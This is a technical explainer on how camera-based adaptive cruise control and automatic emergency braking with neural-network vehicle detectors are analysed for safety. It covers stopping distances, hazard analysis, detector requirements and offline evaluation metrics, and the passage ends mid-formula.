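# Safety assurance of camera-based adaptive cruise control and frontal collision avoidance with learned detectors

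## How a camera-based system follows a vehicle and brakes for it

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that brakes hard when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Both need the position of the vehicle ahead. In many cars this comes from a learned detector, a neural network trained on images to locate vehicles in the camera picture. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that such a car will not run into the vehicle in front.

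NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, made automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on new cars and light trucks in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). According to the rule, the United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. About 90 percent of the light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of AEB, but the voluntary commitment behind that figure covered only low speeds, and most of the deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h.

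Engineers call the car under test the "ego vehicle" and the vehicle ahead of it in the same lane the "lead vehicle". An ego vehicle approaching a stopped lead vehicle at 100 km/h is a hard case for both functions and an ordinary one on a motorway.

### Cruise control, warning and emergency braking

ACC works continuously while it is switched on, and it brakes gently. The traffic simulations in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) limit its commanded acceleration and braking to 3 m/s², which the paper describes as consistent with the comfort limits of commercial systems. At that rate, a car needs about nine seconds to stop from 100 km/h.

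The international standard for ACC requires less than many drivers probably assume. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), a full-speed-range system tries to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, within its limited braking, but need not react to stationary or slow-moving objects. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, at ballot in 2026, keeps that wording. A car can therefore meet the standard even if its ACC ignores a vehicle that was already stationary when it came into view.

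Forward collision warning sounds an alert and shows a symbol when the system estimates that a collision may be imminent, but leaves the braking to the driver. AEB acts last. According to NHTSA, one part of it brakes automatically if the driver does not respond to the warning, and the other adds force if the driver brakes too weakly. AEB brakes much harder than ACC. Under the EU rule for heavy vehicles, as reproduced by Eurlexa (2022), the emergency phase starts when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². A passenger car on dry asphalt can brake at more than twice that rate. The US standard, as printed in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires warning and braking to work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, though its tests do not require the warning if ACC is engaged. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, and The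 National Law Review reports that the Department of Transportation is preparing a proposal to give them two more years.

Neither function replaces the driver. *Safety*, a documentation page for openpilot (driver-assistance software from the company comma), describes ACC as a system that needs an alert driver at all times and requires that the driver can take over immediately with the brake pedal or cancel button. Under UN Regulation 152, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation for cars and vans, the driver can also override AEB by steering deliberately or pressing the accelerator to the floor (kick-down).

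It is doubtful how far a safety argument can rely on that driver. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, found in 2026 that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes of Fords using the hands-free system BlueCruise. The car's driver monitoring was poor at detecting distraction, and drivers could switch off AEB while BlueCruise was steering. A safety argument that treats AEB as a backup for ACC must therefore show that AEB is on.

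### One frame, from lens to brakes

The camera captures many images, or frames, each second. For each frame, the learned detector outputs a list of boxes around the things it has classified as vehicles, each with a confidence score. Ordinary code then discards the boxes that score below a threshold the designers chose. If the detector reports no vehicle in a frame that contains one, that frame is a miss.

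A tracker links the detector's boxes across successive frames into one object with a history. It is usually ordinary code, often a filter that predicts where the vehicle should appear next and blends that prediction with the detector's output. This lets the system keep following a vehicle that the detector misses in a single frame. It also means a new object has to persist for some frames before the rest of the system acts on it, a delay that matters at 100 km/h.

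Next, the system must pick out the vehicle in its path. This is easy on a straight road, but in a bend, a car in the next lane can appear in the middle of the image while the real lead vehicle is off to one side. The ISO standard for ACC covers this problem under two headings, target discrimination and curve capability. Typically, a second network finds the lane, and a conventional geometric calculation determines which bounding box lies in it.

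Then come the gap and the closing speed. A single camera does not measure distance, so the system has to infer it, and the simplest way is from size:

gap = focal length × true width ÷ width in the image

Through a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 26 pixels wide at 139 m. If the detector draws the box one pixel too narrow, the distance estimate grows by more than 5 m, which the ego vehicle covers in a fifth of a second. The estimate of closing speed is worse, because it is calculated from the change between distance estimates that each carry such an error. Real systems use better methods, such as locating the point where the tyres meet the road or training a network to output distance directly, but they are still sensitive to small errors at long range.

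From gap and closing speed follows the time to collision (TTC), the time to impact if neither vehicle changes speed:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, a stopped vehicle 139 m ahead is 5.0 seconds away. The US standard starts a test run at the gap that gives a TTC of 5.0 seconds. If the lead vehicle is moving at 20 km/h, the closing speed drops to 22.2 m/s and that gap is 111 m. TTC alone does not show when a car is following too closely. Two cars travelling at 100 km/h with 20 m between them have no closing speed and so no finite TTC, but the rear car is at risk of a collision as soon as the front car brakes. ACC therefore regulates the gap as well.

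A camera can also estimate TTC without knowing the vehicle's true width, by dividing the width of the box by the rate at which it grows. In the example, the box is 26 pixels wide and grows by about 5 pixels a second. At 20 frames a second, that is a quarter of a pixel per frame, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how consistently the detector sizes the box over many frames.

The controller turns these numbers into a demand for acceleration or braking, and the brake system carries it out. In the conventional design, the controller is ordinary, readable code with fixed limits. Comma's *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* caps acceleration in cruise at 1.6 m/s² from standstill, falling to 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s, and applies a further limit in bends so that the car does not speed up when it loses its target there. Whenever the lead vehicle disappears from the detector's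 output, an ACC controller treats the road as open and returns to the set speed.

Some systems replace this chain with an end-to-end network, which maps images to a driving action in one learned step. openpilot contains both designs. In its "Chill" mode, a network detects the lead car and what *openpilot 0.10* (the 2025 release notes) calls a "classical lead policy" sets the speed. In "Experimental" mode, the network sets the speed itself. The model still produces a lead-car output for display, but according to *openpilot 0.11*, the notes for a later release, the end-to-end policy does not use it except in a fallback. An engineer who found that output accurate in every frame of a test could therefore still learn little about why the car braked or failed to brake. Evidence about the safety of such a network has to come mainly from the behavior of the whole car.

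### Camera, radar and lidar

A camera shows what an object is but gives its distance only indirectly. Radar measures distance directly but reveals less about what the object is. It also measures closing speed directly from the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of an echo from an object moving relative to the sensor, and rain, snow and fog hardly affect it. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2021) attributes both these strengths and a weakness to radar's long wavelength. Many surfaces in a street act as flat reflectors for radar, so echoes reach the sensor by indirect paths and it reports "ghost" objects where there are none.

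Radar has difficulty identifying stationary obstacles. To a radar moving at 100 km/h, a stopped car approaches at 100 km/h, but so do sign gantries, bridges and guard rails, so speed cannot distinguish them. Height could, but automotive radars have a small vertical opening angle, and *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) describes how they mistake overhead structures for obstacles on the road. It cites test data recorded by comma in which overhead structures triggered two of the ten AEB braking events that occurred without any action by the driver. Ten events are too few to estimate how often this happens.

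The simple remedy is to discount whatever does not move. *SAFERad* (2025), a framework for using radar data in safety-relevant perception, lists filtering radar points by whether they are static among the known strategies. This removes the bridges, but it also removes the stopped car unless the system saw that car moving and has tracked it since. ISO's wording about an "already tracked vehicle" fits this behavior well.

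In 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, was following another vehicle, which changed lanes to get round a parked fire truck. The Tesla stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h), according to the NTSB. A system that discounts stationary objects would be expected to behave this way, though one crash cannot establish the cause.

A camera avoids the problem in principle, because it can recognize a stopped car by its appearance. But detecting stopped vehicles then depends on the learned detector. Adding radar helps less if the system accepts a stationary radar echo only when the camera confirms it, because the system then ignores a correct echo whenever the detector misses the car. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures distance directly and finely enough to tell a bridge from a car beneath it. However, it costs more than a camera, and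 fog scatters its light.

### A component without a specification

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, study a camera-based ACC in simulation and write the whole loop in one line:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x is the true state (positions, speeds, the gap), e is the environment (such as rain or low light), h is perception, g is the controller and f is the physics of the car. Perception turns the true state into an estimate, and the controller turns the estimate into throttle and brake. The car then moves to a new state, in which the camera takes its next picture.

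Control engineers know how to handle f and g. If h were perfect, or had a known bound on its error, they could compute the set of states from which the car can always stay safe and prove that the car never leaves that set. But a learned detector has no such bound. Its errors depend on light and weather in complicated ways, and in one of the simulated bad-weather scenes the detector did not find the vehicle ahead at all. Miao and colleagues point out that ordinary software engineering also depends on specifications, since a unit test compares a component with a statement of what it should do.

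A requirement such as "report every vehicle within 150 m" is useful, but it is defined in terms of vehicles, while the detector's input is an array of pixels. Nobody has a definition of which pixel arrays contain a vehicle. People can label recorded images one at a time, but this settles the answer only for those images. Conventional verification has to cover all inputs, and it has nothing to check the detector against for the unlabeled ones.

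Radar also has errors that no data sheet lists, such as ghosts, so it differs from a learned detector partly in degree. But an engineer can work out from physics that a guard rail will produce a ghost, whereas a detector's weaknesses can lie in its training data, where reading the code would not reveal them. *openpilot 0.10* gives an example. The filter comma used on training data for the lead-car output had been ignoring 78 percent of low-speed frames. The company says that cutting that share to 52 percent significantly improved the detection of stopped lead cars, especially on a slow approach.

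In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work around the missing specification by describing the detector's errors instead of its workings. They model two kinds of error, misdetection and measurement noise, which lets them prove properties of an ACC controller that receives such errors. The proof depends on the errors they assumed, so measurements are needed to check whether a real detector errs that way in conditions such as fog at dusk.

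### Too little, or for nothing

The system can fail by braking too little or too late, or by false braking, which is braking for an obstacle that is absent or not in the car's path. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) describes balancing these two risks as critical to automatic emergency braking (AEB). The US standard has a test for each. The car must not touch the lead vehicle, and when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, AEB must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver.

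False braking is a safety hazard as well as a nuisance, because a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway surprises whoever is behind it. According to the same paper, existing ACC and AEB designs mostly consider only the vehicle directly ahead. A car that stopped at every uncertain detection would never hit a lead vehicle, but nobody could drive it, so a usable system must also limit false braking.

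Changing the detector's confidence threshold reduces one of the two failures but increases the other. A lower threshold lets the system detect the stopped car sooner, while it is still a couple of dozen pixels wide, but also makes the system mistake more shadows and signs for vehicles and brake unnecessarily. The right threshold depends on how late a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h can detect the stopped car and still stop in time, not on the detector's overall accuracy.

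## Setting requirements for the detector

"Do not hit the vehicle ahead" is a requirement on the whole car, but the detector only draws boxes on an image. To derive requirements for the detector, engineers work backwards from the collision. They calculate the last point at which braking can still prevent it, then determine what the detector must have reported by then.

### Hazards and unsafe braking

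An ego vehicle approaching a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h can brake too late or not at all. It can also brake unnecessarily on a clear road with traffic close behind. The later it brakes for a stopped vehicle, the higher the impact speed. If it brakes at 8 m/s² but starts 10 m too late, it hits the stopped vehicle at about 46 km/h.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). SOTIF includes hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a detector missing a van at dusk. Under ISO 21448, engineers may drop a hazardous behavior from the analysis only if each hazard it leads to is generally controllable or harmless. They must keep false braking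 by AEB in the analysis because the driver behind cannot always avoid a collision, and people may get hurt.

The three hazards are too broad to design from, so Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a control problem, traces them to specific commands. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe its five steps in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*: define the accidents and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, find the scenarios that could cause them, and derive safety requirements. The control structure is a diagram of which components command which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst checks whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, present, too early, too late, out of order, stopped too soon or continued too long.

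*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a simulated AEB system with radar and camera. The table lists the paper's results for the braking command alongside detector errors that could lead to each.

| Unsafe control action | Case for AEB | Possible detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No braking before an imminent collision | Misses the vehicle in frame after frame |
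| Present | Braking although the nearest relevant object is at a safe distance | Draws a box around a shadow, or puts a real vehicle much too close |
| Too late | Braking starts when the gap is already too short | Finds the vehicle late, or puts it too far away |
| Ended too soon | Braking stops while a collision is still imminent | Loses the vehicle during braking |

The exact wording matters when the detector is a neural network. Gautham and colleagues describe the first case as a failure to brake when an object is approaching "and AEB detects an imminent collision". If the detector misses the stopped car, the AEB detects no imminent collision, so its failure to brake does not fit that description. The miss can still appear later in the analysis as faulty sensor data, but it is safer to define the condition by the vehicles' actual positions.

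Gautham and colleagues list an illustrative subset of hazards, which includes an unsafe distance to objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and curbs, and an inappropriate speed. An analyst concerned with false braking should also add an unsafe distance to the vehicle behind. The control structure reveals other hazards that no detector requirement would remove. For example, the throttle may stay open if the AEB controller brakes without updating the speed controller.

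Most of the 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues analyzed only the system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds data preparation, training and the layers of the network to the control structure, so that a developer's choice of settings can also count as an unsafe control action. In their own assessment, based on one AEB system trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSTPA was more comprehensive than plain STPA but slower and more complex. An analysis of the finished car could easily miss causes that arise during development, such as the data filter that kept most low-speed frames out of openpilot's training.

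### Stopping distance

For a stopped lead vehicle, the distance needed is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2b)

where v is the speed of the ego vehicle, t is the total delay before it brakes and b is its deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a delay of 0.5 s costs 13.9 m. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes another 48 m, 62 m in all. ACC braking at 3.5 m/s² takes 110 m, or 124 m with the delay.

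The 3.5 m/s² limit applies to the controller and is well below what the brakes can achieve. According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), ISO 15622 limits ACC deceleration to 5 m/s² at low speed and 3.5 m/s² at high speed. Comma takes openpilot's limits from the same standard, and *Safety* explains that the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. A fourth edition of the standard is in draft, so designers should confirm the value in the operational limits clause of the edition that applies to their car.

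The 124 m is a lower bound, because ACC may not apply its full braking at once. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) cites a limit of 2.5 m/s³ on the average rate at which ACC may increase its deceleration at speeds above 20 m/s. At that rate, the car needs 1.4 s to reach 3.5 m/s², and the stopping distance rises to 143 m, slightly more than the 139 m at which the US AEB test begins. The paper's simulations use gentler braking, with deceleration growing at 1.5 m/s³ to a maximum of 3 m/s², which would raise the stopping distance to 170 m.

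The ISO standard for ACC exempts stationary and slow-moving objects, so the designer decides whether ACC stops for a stationary vehicle. For a car at 100 km/h, "slow-moving" means less than 10 km/h. Even when the car is already following a vehicle, the standard requires it to stop only if that vehicle brakes gradually from below 10 m/s (36 km/h). If the ACC ignores stationary targets, the owner's manual must mention this. The detector then has to find the stopped vehicle in time for emergency braking, and the driver has to handle whatever emergency braking does not.

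The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, light and weather conditions for which the system is designed. It affects the calculation through v and b. The AEB example in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), a study of automated hazard analysis, has an ODD that includes rain and snow. A deceleration of 8 m/s² requires a dry road. If a wet road allows 5 m/s², the emergency stop takes 91 m, and if snow allows 2.5 m/s², it takes 168 m. A designer who includes snow in the ODD must therefore either require a much longer detection range or lower the maximum speed. Excluding snow does not remove the hazard, because drivers may still use the system in snow, and ISO 21448 explicitly extends the search for hazards beyond the ODD.

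### Where half a second goes

The 0.5 s has to cover everything from light reaching the camera to full braking. Here is one possible split for a camera running at 20 frames a second. The values are illustrative, and a real project would measure them.

| Step | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing and reading out the image | 50 ms | 1.4 m |
| Running the detector | 50 ms | 1.4 m |
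| Confirming the object in two more frames | 100 ms | 2.8 m |
| Selecting the target and computing the command | 50 ms | 1.4 m |
| Building up brake pressure | 250 ms | 6.9 m |
| Total | 500 ms | 13.9 m |

A delay requirement also has to state when the clock starts and stops. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* requires its AEB system to initiate braking within 300 ms. The system in the table issues its command after 250 ms, so it would pass if the clock starts when the camera exposes the first frame in which the detector finds the car. But if the car was already in view and the detector missed it in ten earlier frames, another half-second is not counted, and the detection range requirement has to cover it.

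### Following a moving vehicle

When the lead vehicle is moving, it also needs some distance to stop, and the ego vehicle can follow more closely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe driving that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017, gives the minimum gap as

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

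or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear (ego) vehicle
- v_f, the speed of the front (lead) vehicle
- ρ, the response time of the ego vehicle
- a, the most it may accelerate during that time
- b_r, the least it will brake afterwards
- b_f, the most the lead vehicle may brake

The formula describes a bad case in which the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle is still accelerating, and the ego vehicle then brakes only moderately. With both cars at 100 km/h, a response time of 0.5 s, ego acceleration of 2 m/s², ego braking of 6 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the formula gives 13.9 + 0.25 + 69.0 − 48.2 ≈ 35 m.

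Nearly half of the 35 m gap comes from the assumed difference in braking between the two cars. If the ego vehicle also brakes at 8 m/s², 18 m is enough. If it has only ACC braking of 3.5 m/s², it needs 84 m. Increasing the response time from 0.5 s to 1 s raises the gap from 35 m to 54 m. The acceleration term accounts for only 5 m, but it is relevant to a camera system because an ACC that loses its target may speed up towards it.

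The shortest time gap that ISO allows a driver to select is 0.8 s, which is 22 m at 100 km/h. A car with that setting complies with the ACC standard but not with RSS under these assumptions. The standard also requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 s (42 to 61 m at the same speed), which would satisfy both.

No choice of braking values covers a lead vehicle that hits something and stops almost instantly, or one that changes lanes and reveals a stopped car. In the second case, v_f drops to zero and the required gap becomes 83 m, whatever gap the ego vehicle had been keeping. RSS also assumes that positions and speeds are known, so if a system uses it as a runtime monitor fed by the same camera, errors in the camera's estimates affect the monitor too.

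The formula also applies to the driver behind. Suppose this driver reacts in 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes for nothing at 8 m/s² to a standstill, the driver needs a 44 m gap to avoid hitting it. If the ego vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², the driver can brake harder than it does, and about 4 m is enough. False emergency braking is therefore far more dangerous than false ACC braking.

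### From pixels to metres

The distances so far are true distances, and the car has only an estimate. Estimating range from image size works with height as well as width, and the geometry gives the size of the error. A vehicle of height H at distance Z and its image of height h behind a lens of focal length f form similar triangles, so h ÷ f = H ÷ Z, and

Z = f × H ÷ h

with f and h in pixels. Differentiating with respect to h gives the range error that follows from an error Δh in the height of the box:

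ΔZ ≈ Z² ÷ (f × H) × Δh

The error in the distance estimate grows with the square of the distance. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, which has a wider view than the one in the earlier example, a vehicle 1.5 m high is 29 pixels high at 62 m. An error of one pixel then shifts the estimate by about 2 m. At 124 m, the vehicle is 14.5 pixels high, and the same error shifts the estimate by 8.5 m. At 143 m, the shift is more than 11 m. A longer lens reduces the error in proportion to its focal length but narrows the view.

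Random one-pixel errors partly cancel out over several frames, but the error from a wrong assumption about H does not. If the stopped car is 1.4 m high and the system assumes 1.5 m, every estimate is 7 percent too long, so at 62 m the car appears to be at 66 m. For a sports car 1.2 m high at the same distance, the estimate is 78 m. However good its detector is, a system that measures range only by the height of the box cannot hold a 2 m limit for all cars, so it also needs a cue that does not depend on the vehicle's size.

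The direction of a distance error also matters, because overestimating the distance delays braking, while underestimating it makes the car brake early. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) therefore require the predicted box to cover the whole object, as seen from the car, and to be no farther away than the object. Because a box that is too large and too far away can still cover the object in the image, they also compare the nearest corners and the front edges as seen from above. They do not require the correct class, since the car should not hit objects of any class.

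Liao and colleagues concede that a detector could meet the requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. A range requirement therefore needs to limit both overestimates and underestimates of distance, with a tighter limit on overestimates. Miao and colleagues call such a bound a perception contract if it contains the detector's actual outputs for each true state and if a controller that receives any output within it keeps the car safe.

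### Runs of misses and false braking

A tracker can bridge a single missed frame, so the requirement should limit the number of consecutive misses. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), 27.3 percent of highway-following runs ended in a collision when the lead vehicle disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s. Braking started 0.6 s late on average, partly because the controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared. The study concerned deliberate attacks on lidar, so the percentage does not carry over to cameras, but any tracker that drops an object and has to confirm it again would cause the same extra delay. A limit of four frames, or 0.2 s, leaves some margin below 0.4 s. At 100 km/h, the car travels 5.6 m in that time. How often real detectors exceed this limit must be measured.

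For false braking, the AEB example in ISO 21448 takes human drivers as its benchmark. As Betschinske and colleagues explain it, unintended braking by the AEB must not be more likely than a rear-end collision caused by people. The average distance between such collisions is

B = M ÷ A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. With the nearly 2.2 million police-reported US crashes of this kind in 2019, and the roughly 5 trillion km that US drivers cover in a year, B is about 2.3 million km. Police reports omit many minor collisions, so the true distance is shorter and this target errs on the strict side, as the example in the standard recommends. It is also strict in counting every false braking event as if it caused a collision. In the other direction, the comparison ignores the collisions that AEB fails to prevent.

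To demonstrate such a rate with 95 percent confidence, a test fleet would have to drive about 7 million km without a false braking event, assuming these events follow a Poisson distribution, as in the standard's example. That model requires events to be independent and occur at a constant rate, so it does not fit cases such as a bridge that triggers the brakes of every passing car.

### The requirements table

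For the stopped vehicle at 100 km/h on a dry, straight road, these pieces add up to the following example.

| Requirement | Emergency braking (8 m/s²) | ACC braking (3.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 70 m | 160 m |
| Range estimate too long by at most | 2 m at 62 m | 11 m at 143 m |
| Delay | 0.5 s to full braking | 0.5 s, then 1.4 s of gradual build-up |
| Longest run of misses | 4 frames (0.2 s) | 4 frames (0.2 s) |
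| False braking | Less than once in 2.3 million km | Separate, looser limit |

The detection range is the stopping distance plus the range error plus the distance covered during the longest run of missed frames. This gives 62 + 2 + 6 m for emergency braking and 143 + 11 + 6 m for ACC. A team can therefore relax one requirement by tightening another. If it cannot get the range error for emergency braking below 5 m, it can require 3 m more detection range, and if it saves 100 ms in the brakes, it can allow two more missed frames. The detector requirements for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians and has a public safety case, take a similar form.

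The requirement in the false-braking row is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At 100 km/h and 20 frames a second, 2.3 million km is about 1.7 billion frames. Waiting for a detection to be confirmed in consecutive frames before braking reduces false braking. If the detector reported a nonexistent vehicle in one frame in a thousand, and these errors were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion frames, close to the target. But a shadow that looks like a car in one frame probably looks like one in the next, so waiting for three frames gives much less protection than it would if the errors were independent, and each additional frame adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance.

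Raising the confidence threshold has a similar drawback. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses 0.75 and describes 0.70 to 0.80 as common in safety-critical work, because thresholds in that range filter out many false detections. But at 160 m the stopped car is only 11 pixels high, and a detector will often give such a small object a low score. The paper also warns that a sudden drop in the score of a critical object could make the car stop braking too early. A designer can reduce that risk with two thresholds, a high one to start braking and a lower one to continue.

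Giving the two functions separate thresholds removes some of the conflict. ACC needs to detect cars at long range, where the evidence is weak, but its false braking is mild enough for most following drivers to handle. AEB must almost never brake falsely, but it does not need to act until the car ahead is 70 m away and 26 pixels high. Separate thresholds work only if the detector outputs low-scoring boxes with their scores. If it discards everything below 0.75, ACC loses weak early detections it could have used.

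## Measuring the detector on recorded images

An offline test checks the detector against the requirements table, using recorded images in which people have marked the vehicles. It is fast enough to repeat after every change. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), scoring a detector from logged data took about four minutes, while driving with it along the simulated routes took three days. But the recording stays the same whatever the detector reports, so an offline test cannot show what the car would have done next.

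### Recordings and labels

The recordings have to represent the ODD. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) lists the ODD of an automated parking system in a numbered table, with entries such as a minimum lane width and a top speed of 2.8 m/s, and bases its test scenarios on that table. A table for motorway driving would include rain, low sun, tunnels, bends and trailers, and each entry needs its own recordings. A fleet rarely meets vehicles standing in a motorway lane, so a team will probably have to stage many of these scenes on a closed road. Gaps in the test set are easy to overlook. Esen and Liao's detector usually failed to recognize animals, which its training images did not contain, and a test set without animals would not have revealed this.

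Public datasets help only partly. nuScenes, one of the most widely used, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), it has labels for two frames per second, and its scoring leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar echo. At 20 frames a second, a detector could miss an object in four consecutive frames between two labels without affecting the score, so a test of the example requirements needs a label in every frame. A stopped car far ahead is also more likely than a near one to return no echo and be left out of the score.

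Consecutive frames of one approach are nearly identical. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, the detector can score well by memorizing the scene. nuScenes therefore assigns whole scenes to each set, with 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, as *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports. A stricter split also keeps all recordings of the same stretch of road or staged vehicle in one set. Engineers use the validation set to choose the confidence threshold and use the test set only for the final evaluation. If they study its failures and retrain the detector, they need new recordings for the next test.

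Besides a box, each label needs the vehicle's type, its true distance, how much of the vehicle is hidden, and the light and weather. Annotators cannot judge distance from the image to within 2 m at 62 m, for the same reason that this is difficult for the detector. Lidar or a satellite receiver in the staged vehicle can supply the true distance. The detector should run exactly as it does in the car, with the same image resolution and threshold. Halving the resolution would shrink a car at 160 m from 11 pixels high to fewer than six.

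### Precision, recall and average precision

To score the output, a program matches the detector's boxes to the labeled ones. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the two boxes ÷ area covered by either

A perfect match gives 1, and a common rule accepts a box as correct from 0.5 or 0.7 upwards. Two ratios then summarize the counts:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the detector reported

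recall = vehicles found ÷ all vehicles labeled

A recall of 95 percent means a miss rate of 5 percent. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values for the object classes.

nuScenes matches boxes differently, by the distance between their centers on the ground, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Its overall figure, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

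These scores are useful for comparing detectors, but a box can pass the matching rule and still violate the requirement. Suppose the detector draws a box around the stopped car at 62 m with the correct width but only 70 percent of the correct height. Its IoU is 0.7, so it counts as correct, but a system that computes distance from the box's height would put the car at 89 m. The mAP also includes thresholds the car never uses and classes irrelevant to following a vehicle, such as traffic cones.

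Overall recall can hide even a complete failure on a group of objects that makes up a small share of the test set. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 labeled vehicles, of which 200 are standing in the ego lane more than 60 m away. A detector that finds 30 percent of these 200 and 97 percent of the others has an overall recall of 95.7 percent, although it misses 140 of the vehicles that the test is meant to check.

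### Breaking down the results

Engineers find such failures by computing recall and distance error separately for each distance range, light level, type of weather, type of vehicle and degree of occlusion (how much of the vehicle is hidden). The distance ranges should follow the requirements, with one just beyond 62 m for emergency braking and another around 143 to 160 m for ACC.

Five distances, four light levels, four kinds of weather, five vehicle types and three degrees of occlusion make 1,200 combinations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 1 percent of approaches takes about 300 independent approaches without a failure. Each approach covers all five distances, which leaves 240 combinations to test. At 300 approaches each, they would take 72,000 approaches, far more than a team can stage. The team therefore has to concentrate on combinations that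 the hazard analysis marks as dangerous, such as a dark trailer at dusk, and state how many approaches support each result, so that readers can see which combinations lack evidence.

It is better to evaluate the detector over a whole approach than on single frames. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrians and cyclists at a junction, counts a collision as avoided only if the system perceives the person in at least three consecutive frames and early enough to stop by braking at 7.72 m/s². The same idea works for recorded approaches to a stopped vehicle. For each approach, the test can record the distance at which the detector first confirms the vehicle, the longest run of misses after that, and the largest overestimate of distance. All three can be compared directly with the requirements table.

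### Scores that weigh errors by their danger

Researchers have also tried to make the score reflect how dangerous an error is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2020, uses the safe distances of RSS to identify objects that could lead to a collision and penalizes the detector for missing them. *EPSM* (2025) scores lane and object detection together, since a lane detection error can change which vehicles count as critical.

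Liao and colleagues turned their rule that a box should cover the whole object and be no farther away into a measure called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC):

USC = share of the true box that the reported box covers in the image × distance ratio

The distance ratio compares the true distance with the reported distance at the object's nearest, leftmost and rightmost visible points, and never exceeds 1. If the detector gives the right dimensions for the car at 62 m but places it 2 m too near, the USC score is 1. If it places the same box 2 m too far away, the score is about 0.91, although the IoU between the three-dimensional boxes is the same in both cases. This is a mild penalty for an error equal to the full 2 m allowance, so an average USC score cannot replace a check of the distance requirement.

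In the 2022 version of the study, Liao and colleagues scored public camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes and found that the more accurate ones were not necessarily safer by this measure. They also trained a camera detector with a penalty for incomplete coverage, which left its accuracy about the same and made it much safer by their own score. They acknowledged that it was still unknown whether any of this made a car safer.

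Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express a miss as the braking it would demand. For a stopped vehicle at distance R, the deceleration needed is

b = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

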